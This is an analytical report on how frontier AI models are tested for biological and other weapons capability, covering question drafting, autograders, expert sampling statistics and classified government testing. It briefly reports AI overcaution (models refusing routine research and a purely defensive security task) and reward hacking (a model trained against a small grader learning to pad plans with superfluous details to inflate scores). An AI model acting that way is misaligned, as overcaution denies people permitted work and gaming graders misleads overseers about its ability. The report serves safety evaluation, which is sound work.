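For *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 candidate questions and kept about one in seven. They removed duplicates, then dropped questions that wouldn't show whether a model gives any uplift, and finally checked the rest for general quality. In their summary, they don't report how many questions each step removed, or whether people or software did the filtering.

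The cut for uplift depended on what a person could find without AI. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) lists four reasons for keeping a question: the information might not be on the web, the question was too complex for simple searches, the answer would take a long time to find (possibly several hours), or a search had given a wrong answer. These sound like the conclusions of people who had tried to find the answers, which would make this the most labor-intensive cut. If each search took ten minutes, 3,000 candidates would take 500 hours, so removing duplicates first saves substantial work.

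If an AI agent did the searching, it might find an answer that a person with a search engine would miss, and the test makers would then discard a question on which AI gives uplift. An agent could still sort the candidates, for instance by flagging questions whose answers appear on the first page of search results, and a person could quickly confirm them.

B3 also shows that much of the work of varying questions is clerical. One version of the set names a particular bacterium in each prompt, another replaces it with a placeholder, and a third has placeholders for both the bacterium and the place. Software can fill the placeholders at random. Someone still had to check the answers, and in a few cases the pilot model had mistaken the name of a bacterium for Brussels sprouts.

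Choosing between real weapons agents and harmless stand-ins, however, requires a judgement about hazard. Many test makers prefer stand-ins, to avoid spreading dangerous information. Ackerman and colleagues objected that a model's performance with a stand-in may be a poor guide to its performance with the real agent, because the published information about them differs. Less has been published about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, but a good deal may have been published about their history as weapons.

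They felt able to use real names because B3 has no answer key, which reduces the amount of dangerous information in the set. Without a key, specialists did not have to write and agree on answers, but the work shifted to marking, and 15 experts graded one model's answers in the pilot. A developer testing many versions of a model would need experts to do this marking repeatedly.

#### BioTIER

BioTIER began with three risk sets, drawn up by hand and divided into themes and categories. The first contains the narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, the second contains research with legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse, and the third contains ordinary biology that a model should never refuse to discuss. Then 15 specialists wrote the 542 prompts, an average of 36 each, and a prompt needed the reviewers' consensus after three rounds of review. Even if only one person read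 each prompt in each round, that comes to more than 1,600 readings, so the reviewing may well have taken longer than the writing.

After experts approved the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro scored each one three times on a five-level scale for detail, creativity, implied skill and practicality, and the researchers averaged the scores. Specialists then wrote more prompts to fill the gaps this analysis revealed, and those went through the same review. Scoring prompts this way is a good use of a model, because counting what a set contains is tedious for experts and a wrong score does little harm, at worst leading to a few unnecessary prompts or leaving a gap open.

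The specialists also varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts, so that a model couldn't do well just by refusing anything with an alarming word in it. AI could do some of this rewriting, but Marshall and colleagues wrote the prompts by hand because they wanted them to resemble what real users type. The same prompts can be used to test many models, so this work doesn't have to be repeated for each one. The researchers ran the set on 52 models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the release of the Beam model, also includes BioTIER results.

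#### BioSecBench-Refusal

BioSecBench-Refusal has 14 authors and fewer than eight tasks per author. Most tasks come with files that an agent has to analyse, such as genetic sequences, protein structures or datasets, so the writer has to prepare data as well as a question. The 61 "Routine" tasks resemble legitimate research, and each refers to a published study in which the task would have been relevant. The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional requests whose hazard is hidden in the data and can't be seen in the wording.

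A general-purpose model could help find published studies and adapt them into Routine tasks. The Red-Team tasks are harder to delegate, since the writer has to invent a plausible project, hide a real danger in it and make sure that a careful reader could find it. Wintermute and colleagues had human reviewers label the kinds of risk in each task. In one version of the test, the model being tested has to accept or refuse the task and name a risk. Software can then check its answer against the reviewers' labels, which saves marking time on every later run.

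#### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and asked it to write multiple-choice questions. They told it that each question should have a single correct answer that experts would know without seeing the abstract, and should be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it. The models under test then answered the questions with and without the abstracts.

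The researchers describe no expert review or filtering of the questions between this prompt and the models' scores. The scores are a partial check. Models did well when they had the abstract, even if their training data had been filtered, which suggests that the abstract usually contained the answers. The scores don't show that each question had only one defensible answer, or that experts would have known it.

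The shortcut was reasonable for this study because it compared versions of the same small model, and a faulty question affects all the versions in much the same way. That does not help a developer comparing a score with a threshold, because every faulty question moves the score by an unknown amount.

The design also used more expert judgement than it seems to. The abstracts came from a collection that accompanies the 1,273 expert-written multiple-choice biology questions in the widely used Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). The benchmark's makers had already decided which papers were relevant to biological threats, so Claude never had to choose the subject.

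### What is lost when a model drafts

Abstracts report what a study found and usually leave out the practical difficulties of the work, so questions drafted from them tend to test published facts. They probably wouldn't cover the kind of laboratory problems in the Virology Capabilities Test, which specialists wrote from their own experience. A larger collection of papers wouldn't fix this, because much practical knowledge never gets written down. Drafting questions from laboratory notebooks or interviews might, but someone would have to collect that material first.

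The direct comparisons of AI-written and human-written questions come from education. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) compared the two using reading questions for Portuguese primary-school pupils. The AI-written questions were about as difficult as the human-written ones and about as good at separating strong pupils from weak ones. A few of the AI-written questions were unclear or nonsensical, and some answer options needed rewording. This is encouraging, although any adult can check primary-school reading questions.

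Results from university courses are worse. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), a study of data science teaching, instructors typically had to generate at least 15 questions to get five good ones. Even with the course materials, the model wrote some questions with no correct option and one that relied on a concept it had made up. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) cites evidence that students sometimes score lower on AI-written questions that experts had reviewed favourably, so expert approval doesn't guarantee that a question is as easy or hard as it looks.

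If one draft in three were also good enough to keep in virology, a specialist would have to read three drafts for each question kept. That might still be quicker than writing a short multiple-choice question. Reviewing drafts probably wouldn't be quicker for tasks like those in BioSecBench-Refusal, where the reviewer would have to work through the data files to check whether the hazard was there. A test maker could measure this cheaply by giving specialists a mixture of AI-written and expert-written questions, without saying which was which, and recording how long they took and what they rejected.

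Models also judge difficulty poorly. In *QuantumBench* (2025), a test of quantum science, human experts rated most questions as easy or standard, while GPT-5 spread its ratings about evenly from easy to one level above standard. The researchers suspected that long descriptions and many equations led the model to overrate elementary problems. A test maker who asked a model for "expert-level" questions might get elementary ones full of technical language.

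A common remedy is to try the questions on models and discard the easy ones. *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, by the blogger cameronrwolfe, describes how the makers of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, ran eight models on an older set and removed the 5,886 questions that most of them answered correctly. This takes no expert time and delays saturation. But it can mislead in a dangerous-capability test, because a question that every model answers correctly may be the one that helps an attacker. If test makers delete those questions, a low score on the rest is weak evidence of how much help the model gives. They should keep the easy questions that matter and report the scores on them separately.

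Experts write flawed questions too. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology part of WMDP, a widely used set of expert-written questions, while random guessing would score 25%. They then removed every question that three AI models could answer from the options alone, which cut the set by about a third, from 1,273 questions to 868. Test makers could run the same simple automatic check on AI-written questions before a specialist reads them.

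### Judging whether an answer would help an attacker

A question can pass all of these checks and still not measure a dangerous ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP correctly, while several 2024 studies found that the models of the time gave people no significant uplift over the internet. Part of the problem is the multiple-choice format, since an attacker never has four options to choose from. The rest is the questions' subject matter, which someone who understands attacks has to judge.

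BioSecBench-Refusal includes a rare test of whether AI can make this judgement. When asked to accept or refuse each Red-Team task, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of them, compared with 13% when they received the tasks as ordinary requests. They missed most of the hidden hazards even when warned that a task might raise a biosecurity concern. These figures are preliminary because the developers' safety filters blocked many requests before the models could reason about them, and a model without filters might do better. Even so, a model that overlooks a hazard that specialists deliberately included shouldn't decide alone which questions belong in a test.

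BioTIER provides similar evidence. Almost every developer had a blind spot for one theme in the high-risk sets, and most of the 52 models answered every question in it. This may only mean that the developers hadn't trained their models to refuse such questions, since a model can answer questions on a topic that it would label dangerous if asked. But if the models couldn't identify the theme as dangerous, a test maker who asked one of them to list hazardous topics would probably have got a list without it. The specialists included this one because they had worked out the themes themselves before any model was given the set.

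Safety filters also hinder drafting. On the Routine tasks of BioSecBench-Refusal, which come from published research, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% depending on the model and the software around it. These rates can change quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again in July, and the share of high-risk requests refused rose for one model and fell for two, each changing by 12 to 28 percentage points. A specialist firm that built its drafting process on a public model could find that the model had started refusing its requests. Developers can use versions of their own models without safety training, as Anthropic did when it tested Opus 4.6, but outside test makers would need developers to give them access.

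## Can AI mark the answers?

Someone has to mark a new set of free-text answers for every new model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with two models that anyone can download, describes a test based on 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI turned them into short-answer questions, which made the test harder and more realistic but meant that every answer needed marking.

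An autograder can mark the answers cheaply, but studies comparing autograders with experts have mostly looked at fact-checking rather than hazard judgement.

### Building an autograder

Experts write a rubric for each question, listing what a good answer contains and how many points each part earns. A model then marks each answer using the question and rubric. Experts mark a sample of the same answers without seeing the model's marks. The team looks at where the marks disagree, corrects the rubric or the model's instructions, and tries again.

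Most of the expert time goes into the rubric. For *PRBench*, a test of legal and financial reasoning, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 marking criteria, about 18 per task (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). Each criterion had to be a single yes-or-no question that most readers would answer the same way, and had to include everything the marker needed to know. Each one carried a weight between −10 and 10, so an answer could lose points for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric. When another expert checked the finished criteria, agreement on their validity was 93.9%.

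When writing rules like these, an expert decides once that a good answer must mention a particular precaution, and the model only has to check whether each answer mentions it. A criterion such as "shows a good understanding of the procedure" would leave the model to judge what counts as a good understanding.

AI can draft rubrics when it has the right source material. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used a model to extract research goals and marking criteria from published papers. Machine-learning experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good research plan. But the model was working from papers that contained a solution, and many questions in a biological test are included because the answer is hard to find, so no such paper exists.

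The marking instructions also need refining. Goel and colleagues found that models small enough to run on their own machines marked too leniently. Telling a model to list a plan's weaknesses before marking it made the marks stricter and closer to those of larger models.

OpenAI followed the same steps for a set of long-form biological questions, which cover five stages in creating a biological threat. It wrote the questions and rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The autograder was a version of OpenAI's o1-preview model without its safety measures. A public model might refuse to mark hazardous answers, just as some refuse to help draft questions. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models investigate computers that an intruder has broken into. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one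 of the ten scenarios, although the task was purely defensive.

OpenAI then compared the autograder's marks with those of one "trusted biosecurity expert", and changed both the rubric and the autograder in response. Its account of the check doesn't give the number of answers the expert marked or how often the two agreed.

A single expert checking the marks can still find many errors. The expert might notice that the autograder gives credit for naming a technique without explaining it, or that it rejects a sound method the rubric's writers forgot. Any competent specialist would recognise such errors, and correcting them improves the marking of every later model.

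One expert's marks don't show whether another expert would have given the same ones. Without that comparison, 80% agreement is hard to interpret, because two specialists might agree no more often than that, or much more often. One person is also unlikely to know all five stages equally well. If the checker and the rubric's writers share a mistaken belief about what attackers find difficult, the check will confirm the mistake.

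If a team revises a rubric to fit the expert's marks on one set of answers, the AI's agreement with the expert on that set will look better than it should, so the final check needs a fresh sample. Having a second expert mark even fifty of the same answers would also help a good deal, at modest cost.

### How closely do autograders agree with experts?

Raw agreement can be misleading, because two markers will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

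κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the markers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each awards each mark. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose an expert and an autograder each pass half of the answers. By chance they would both pass a quarter and both fail a quarter, so p_e is 0.5. If they agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8. Now suppose an expert considers 1% of answers dangerous and the autograder labels every answer safe. The two agree on 99% of answers even though the autograder misses every dangerous one. But p_e is also 0.99, so kappa is 0.

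Three studies compared AI markers with experts on very different kinds of work.

| Study | What the markers judged | Expert sample | Agreement between AI and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether a report on a break-in found specific problems and planned their repair | One expert, 60 checkpoints, 10 model runs for each | Weighted κ 0.94 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Whether legal and financial answers met specific criteria | Two experts, 101 tasks | κ 0.535 to 0.605 |
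| Goel and colleagues | The quality of machine-learning research plans | Three experts for each of 100 research goals | κ 0.297 |

The highest figure needs careful interpretation. Security experts broke each of Wang and colleagues' scenarios into checkpoints, such as a particular malicious file that a good report should mention. A report could earn up to three points for finding the problem and two for the repair plan. Three AI models from different developers marked every report, and the researchers averaged their marks.

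The 0.94 is a quadratic-weighted kappa, which counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so on the three-point scale a one-point difference counts a ninth as much as a three-point difference. This suits graded marks, but it usually gives a higher figure than plain kappa when most disagreements are small. The AI and expert marks were within one point of each other for 98% of checkpoints, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a marker who gave every repair plan one point out of two would never be off by more than one. Pairs of AI markers gave identical marks on only 72% to 75% of checkpoints.

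The AI markers were slightly stricter than the expert. This is the wrong way to err in a dangerous-capability assessment, because it makes the model look less capable and therefore safer. The researchers found the strictness reassuring because it won't exaggerate a model's ability.

Akyürek and colleagues used two experts, so they could also measure how well the experts agreed with each other. The two experts and three AI models each made roughly 3,500 yes-or-no decisions about answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.589. Average agreement with the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers chose o4-mini because it cost less. Replacing one expert with o4-mini would therefore change the marks about as much as replacing that expert with another. These figures don't show whether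 the experts or the models marked the answers correctly.

The low figure comes from a study in which marking takes more judgment. Goel and colleagues recruited 25 experts, who spent 225 hours comparing pairs of research plans on soundness, feasibility and likely results. Three leading models followed the same guidelines, and their majority vote agreed only weakly with the experts' verdict. The researchers concluded that AI marks were noisy for individual plans but useful on average. The models were older than those in *SecRespond*, so newer ones might do better.

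The markers in *SecRespond* and *PRBench* checked for things that experts had already written down, in defensive security work and in law and finance, so neither paper tests hazard judgement. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is closer in subject. Two AI models marked repairs to faulty biology protocols from 0 to 2 by comparing each repair with a correct version, and they could accept different wording. Experts also scored 30% of the responses to check the AI marks. Even if a marker of this kind were perfect, someone else would still have to judge the hazard.

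### Fifteen experts and 942 answers

Ackerman and colleagues rejected automatic marking for the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), holding that its open-ended, long-form answers rule it out. In their pilot, 15 experts rated 942 answers from one model. Some had doctorates in microbiology or a related science, and others knew about biodefence or the covert operations of terrorists and states.

The experts rated each answer on five scales: accuracy, completeness, novelty, how likely a user would be to accept it, and how dangerous it would be to the public if published. Each expert received about 200 to 400 answers, for a total of 3,000 to 6,000 readings. At an assumed five minutes per reading, rating a single model's answers would take 250 to 500 hours. The researchers noted that red teaming takes far more time.

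OpenAI's biological questions also require long answers, so the format alone doesn't rule out an autograder. B3 still calls for caution, because a detailed rubric would put back much of the dangerous information that the set avoids by having no answer key. Two of its scales also require judgments, one about danger and the other about what a user would accept, and nobody has shown that an autograder can make either reliably.

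Accuracy and danger differed widely in the pilot. The experts gave 87.7% of answers at least 6 out of 10 for accuracy, but only 17.8% scored at least 6 for danger, the level at which an answer raises some security concerns. An autograder that measured accuracy perfectly would have rated most of the answers highly without showing which ones raised those concerns.

Experts' marks need processing too. The researchers took the median rating for each answer and discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from it, which moved the medians by less than 2%. The rule is still doubtful for judging danger, because the one expert who gives a high rating may know something the others don't. Asking that expert for a reason would take a few minutes. The researchers also mentioned a Delphi process, a structured way of bringing experts closer to agreement, but it would have taken more time.

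Better software could save the experts some time without affecting their judgement. Twelve experts used a marking tool that displayed all the answers at once, and they found it hard to navigate and hard to read longer answers in. The other three tried a prototype that showed one answer at a time, but a bug made it skip some answers, and all three eventually switched to the first tool. Engineers or a coding model could fix problems like these without knowing any biology.

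### Correcting an autograder with a small expert sample

A developer that wants an average score doesn't need experts to mark everything. Suppose an autograder has marked all N answers to a test, and experts mark a random n of them. The developer can estimate the average mark that the experts would have given to the whole set:

estimate = mean AI score over N answers + mean (expert score − AI score) over n answers

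If the autograder passes five percentage points too many answers, the second term will be about minus five points and cancel the error. The estimate is therefore right on average even when the autograder is biased. A poor autograder makes the estimate less precise, so experts have to mark more answers.

The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would move from one sample to another, is approximately:

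variance = σ²_AI/N + σ²_diff/n

In this formula, σ²_AI is the variance of the AI's marks and σ²_diff is the variance of the gap between expert and AI marks. Adding the two parts is valid when n is much smaller than N. The first part is tiny because AI marks are cheap, which allows a large N. The second part depends on the variance of the gap, which is small if the autograder is usually right.

Suppose a pass-or-fail test has a true pass rate of 50%, and the developer wants to estimate it with a standard error of 0.03, which gives a margin of about six percentage points either way. The variance of the estimate must then be 0.03², or 0.0009. Each mark has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so experts working without an autograder would have to mark 0.25/0.0009 answers, or about 278.

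Now suppose an autograder marks 5,000 answers and is wrong on 10% of them, equally often in each direction. The expert's mark minus the AI's is 0 for 90% of answers, +1 for 5% and −1 for 5%, so the variance of this difference is 0.1. The AI marks contribute 0.25/5,000 = 0.00005 to the variance of the estimate, which leaves 0.00085 of the allowed variance for the expert sample. Experts therefore need to mark about 0.1/0.00085 = 118 answers.

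The same calculation shows how accurate an autograder has to be. At a 50% pass rate, if the autograder makes errors in both directions, its error rate also determines kappa.

| Answers the autograder marks wrongly | Kappa | Answers experts must mark |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 59 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 118 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 236 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 295 |
| 35% | 0.3 | 412 |

An autograder with a kappa of 0.6, close to the best in *PRBench*, would save only 42 of the 278 expert marks, and one with a kappa of 0.3 would require more expert marks than using no autograder. A statistician can reduce the number needed by giving the AI marks less weight in both terms of the estimate. With the best weight, it falls to about 182 for a kappa of 0.6, but only to about 255 for a kappa of 0.3.

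The number of answers that experts mark matters much more than the percentage. Li and colleagues checked 30% of responses. In a set of 2,000 answers, that would mean marking 600, which is more than this level of precision requires. In a set of 100, it would mean marking only 30, which is too few.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which they often aren't. If the 5,000 answers are ten attempts at each of 500 questions, an autograder that misreads one rubric may mismark all ten attempts at that question. Experts should then mark answers to as many different questions as possible. The same problem affects the *SecRespond* comparison, in which the expert's 600 gradings covered only 60 checkpoints.

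The correction also treats the expert's mark as the truth, so it makes the estimate match what that expert would have said, errors included. If two experts in a field agree no better than those in *PRBench* did, the result depends partly on which expert the developer asked.

A developer also has to repeat the expert sample for each new model, because an autograder's errors can change with the answers it marks. Goel and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to write plans that a small AI grader would score highly. The small grader's marks rose throughout training, but a stronger model's marks stopped keeping pace after about 120 steps. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have led the small grader to score them too highly. Expert marks on the early plans wouldn't have corrected the small grader's marks on the later ones.

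### Rare dangerous answers

The average can look good even when a few answers are dangerous. If 1% of answers are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none of them. Experts would have to read 299 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They would still miss most of the others, because 5,000 answers would contain about 50 dangerous ones and a random sample of 299 would include only about three.

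Measuring the rate also takes a lot of expert marking. If the true rate is 0.01, a standard error of 0.03 is too large to be useful, and reducing it to 0.003 without an autograder would take about 1,100 expert marks. An autograder that labels every answer safe would not reduce that number, because an autograder helps only if it recognises the dangerous answers.

### Sending the right answers to experts

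If experts can read only a few hundred answers, the developer can use AI to choose which ones. OpenAI did something similar to detect cheating on tests where its models could browse the web. A classifier flagged suspicious runs, and people reviewed each one.

Suppose an autograder flags 80% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. (These rates are invented for the example.) If 50 out of 5,000 answers were dangerous, it would send about 288 answers to the experts, including 40 of the dangerous ones. A random sample of 288 answers would include about three dangerous ones.

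This estimate depends on the autograder catching 80% of the dangerous answers. The leading models tested on BioSecBench-Refusal correctly refused fewer than a fifth of the tasks with hidden hazards. Judging a request is different from judging an answer, but if an autograder caught only a sixth of the 50 dangerous answers, it would send the experts about eight.

Developers could have the autograder flag accurate and complete answers for experts to read, instead of asking it which answers are dangerous. The B3 pilot suggests that this would miss many of the answers that concern experts. Based on figures from Ackerman and colleagues, about 40% of the answers reached the lower threshold for both accuracy and completeness, so experts would have read about 375 of the 942. But that group included only about 94 of the roughly 168 answers that raised security concerns. The filter would have dropped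 the rest because they were incomplete or partly wrong.

Another option is to have several models mark each answer and send the experts the ones they disagree on. In *SecRespond*, this would have sent at least 28% of marks to the expert, since the two AI markers with the lowest agreement gave the same mark 72% of the time. That would save a good deal of reading, but it wouldn't catch mistakes that all the models make. When marking for danger, it would be safer to send an expert any answer that at least one model flags as possibly dangerous.

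The experts' marks on flagged answers can't go straight into the correction formula, because flagged answers don't represent the rest. To get an overall average, a developer has to have experts mark all the flagged answers and a random sample of the others, then weight each group by its share of all the answers.

The random sample of unflagged answers is also the only check on what the autograder missed, and it is weak. In the invented example, ten dangerous answers would remain among 4,712 unflagged ones, and a sample of 100 would miss all ten about 81% of the time. If experts read 100 and find nothing, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 3%, or about 140 answers. Reading 300 and finding nothing would lower that limit to 1%, or about 47.

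## How can experts guide the work when what they know is secret?

The experts who write rubrics and check an autograder's marks can usually explain their reasons to the engineers, but an expert with a security clearance often can't. If a model's answer touches on classified weapons information, even confirming that the answer is right may reveal something secret. The expert therefore needs to give uncleared engineers guidance they can use without learning the secret.

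The clearest public example is a nuclear classifier that Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced in August 2025. This AI system labels users' conversations with Claude as concerning or benign. It is a safeguard and not a dangerous-capability assessment, because it monitors what people ask and doesn't measure what the model can do. But the way Anthropic and NNSA divided the work could also be used in an assessment.

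### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier

The NNSA's staff began by testing Anthropic's models themselves. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in late 2024 that they had been red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April, and that Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in a top-secret environment before. The staff then had until February to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had unveiled in June. Anthropic didn't disclose the findings.

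After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing nuclear weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and the company's policy and safeguards teams turned it into a classifier.

Checking the classifier was awkward because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the agency to generate test cases, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then made corrections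 and repeated the cycle.

### How good is the classifier?

In preliminary testing on these synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Since every error was a missed concerning prompt, the figures also show how the test was made up:

share of concerning prompts = (1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

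If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were concerning and 81 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones. Eighty-one benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of benign prompts would still have a 44% chance of flagging none of the 81.

A 1% false-positive rate would matter a great deal in real use, where harmless conversations far outnumber concerning ones. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were concerning, the classifier would catch about 95 of them and also flag about 999 harmless ones.

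The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a percentage of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second Anthropic tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, used the extra context to correctly identify them as harmless, so the NNSA didn't have to read them.

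The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but the red teamers were writing deliberately concerning prompts. Anthropic did not estimate how many concerning conversations the classifier misses in real use, which would require someone to read a sample of the conversations it didn't flag. The synthetic test can't provide that estimate, because its prompts were modelled on the NNSA's examples and may not resemble questions from someone who approaches the subject differently.

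Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, makes a more basic objection: a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. This is a good argument against the fear that Claude might repeat a classified design, but it is weaker if a model can put together something sensitive from public sources. A monitor may also still be useful for spotting people who try. The NNSA's year of testing presumably produced evidence about what Claude can do, but the results are secret, so outsiders can't settle the question.

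### What cleared experts can hand over

The arrangement worked because the NNSA's experts put their judgement into a list of indicators that uncleared people could use, and then checked the results themselves. The list let Anthropic's engineers see a pattern from far fewer examples labelled by cleared staff, and the checks meant the engineers didn't have to guess how the indicators applied to borderline cases.

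The list also saved expert time. The NNSA spent a year producing it, and the classifier can apply it to any number of conversations, whereas experts have to repeat red teaming for each model. But the list may go out of date, and Anthropic would depend on the agency to notice.

Cleared experts could hand over several things in a capability assessment, each useful for a different purpose.

| What cleared experts share | What uncleared staff can do with it | What they still can't do |
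|---|---|---|
| Risk indicators | Draft test questions and rubrics | Recognise a danger that isn't on the list |
| Labels on test cases | Correct an autograder | Learn why an expert chose a label |
| Scores for several models | See whether an ability is growing | Find out which part of a task a model has mastered |
| A verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold | Choose safeguards | Tell how close the model was |

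Even experts' labels can leak secrets, because an engineer who sees a thousand of them may be able to work out the rule behind them, though a single label reveals almost nothing. An agency therefore has to consider what the whole set would reveal.

### Would this work for biology and cyber?

The nuclear case was unusually favourable because governments hold the most sensitive knowledge about nuclear weapons, and the NNSA had both the experts and the authority to decide what it could share. No agency has similar control over biological knowledge. Much of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers, and much of the rest is practical skill held by laboratory staff in universities and companies. Experts could list what matters, but the list might be more dangerous than any of the papers behind it, because it would save an attacker the work of finding them. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark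 was published without an answer key for a similar reason.

Indicators would also be less reliable in biology, where legitimate researchers use the same methods and vocabulary as someone planning harm. In BioSecBench-Refusal, specialists hid the hazard in data files, so a monitor that checked only a request's wording would have missed it. The people who need watching may themselves be scientists. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons.

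Most biology experts, however, are free to share what they know, and their work can serve several companies. Major developers share SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic has also offered its nuclear method to the Forum's members.

When a subject is too dangerous to test directly, experts can write questions about a related but harmless one. SecureBio wrote "creative biology" questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, as a rough stand-in for designing new weapons. Biologists with doctorates scored 14% on a subset of them, and Opus 4.6 scored 60.3% on the test. Anthropic expected a model that did badly on the questions to be unable to help with creative weapons work, but could not say what score should cause alarm, so it treated the result as a weak signal.

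A government agency could help developers interpret scores on unclassified questions. It could give, say, ten models both those questions and a classified test of the real danger, then tell developers what score on the unclassified questions tends to go with a worrying result on the classified test, without describing that test. The relationship might no longer hold if developers trained their models on similar questions, so the agency would have to recheck it from time to time.

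Secrecy is less of an obstacle in cyber testing because many attack techniques are public and software can often confirm that an attack worked. Governments do keep some things secret, such as unpublished software flaws, their own hacking methods and what they know about foreign hackers. Uncleared engineers could build a harness and a cyber range with ordinary targets. Cleared staff could then add secret targets and run the test on a classified network, and they would need to release only a score.

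### Classified testing in 2026

The US government already tests models in this way, though it publishes few details. Its specialists come together in a group called the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The founding members included the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.)

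That month CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing in classified environments. NIST said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from across the government give feedback through the taskforce, but NIST didn't say how much of it reaches the developer.

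In June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate process for cyber by executive order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

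Developers therefore get different amounts of feedback on different hazards. For nuclear weapons, Anthropic gets high-level metrics and guidance. For biology, CAISI's red teaming examined whether Opus 4.6 could suggest accurate protocols and practical ideas to experts in a national security context, but Anthropic published none of the findings. For cyber, the order lets the agencies decide how much to share. CBS News reported that the White House had finalised its testing framework by early August and still hadn't published it in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say whether they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the process was "productive", but outsiders can't tell what OpenAI learned.

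Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. She proposed adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and technical staff and don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. This would be an improvement, but the centres work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

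The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the 30-day review might be too short to identify the risks, and that developers could decline to take part. It also pointed out that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

CAISI itself has become less open. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), the centre, since renamed, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

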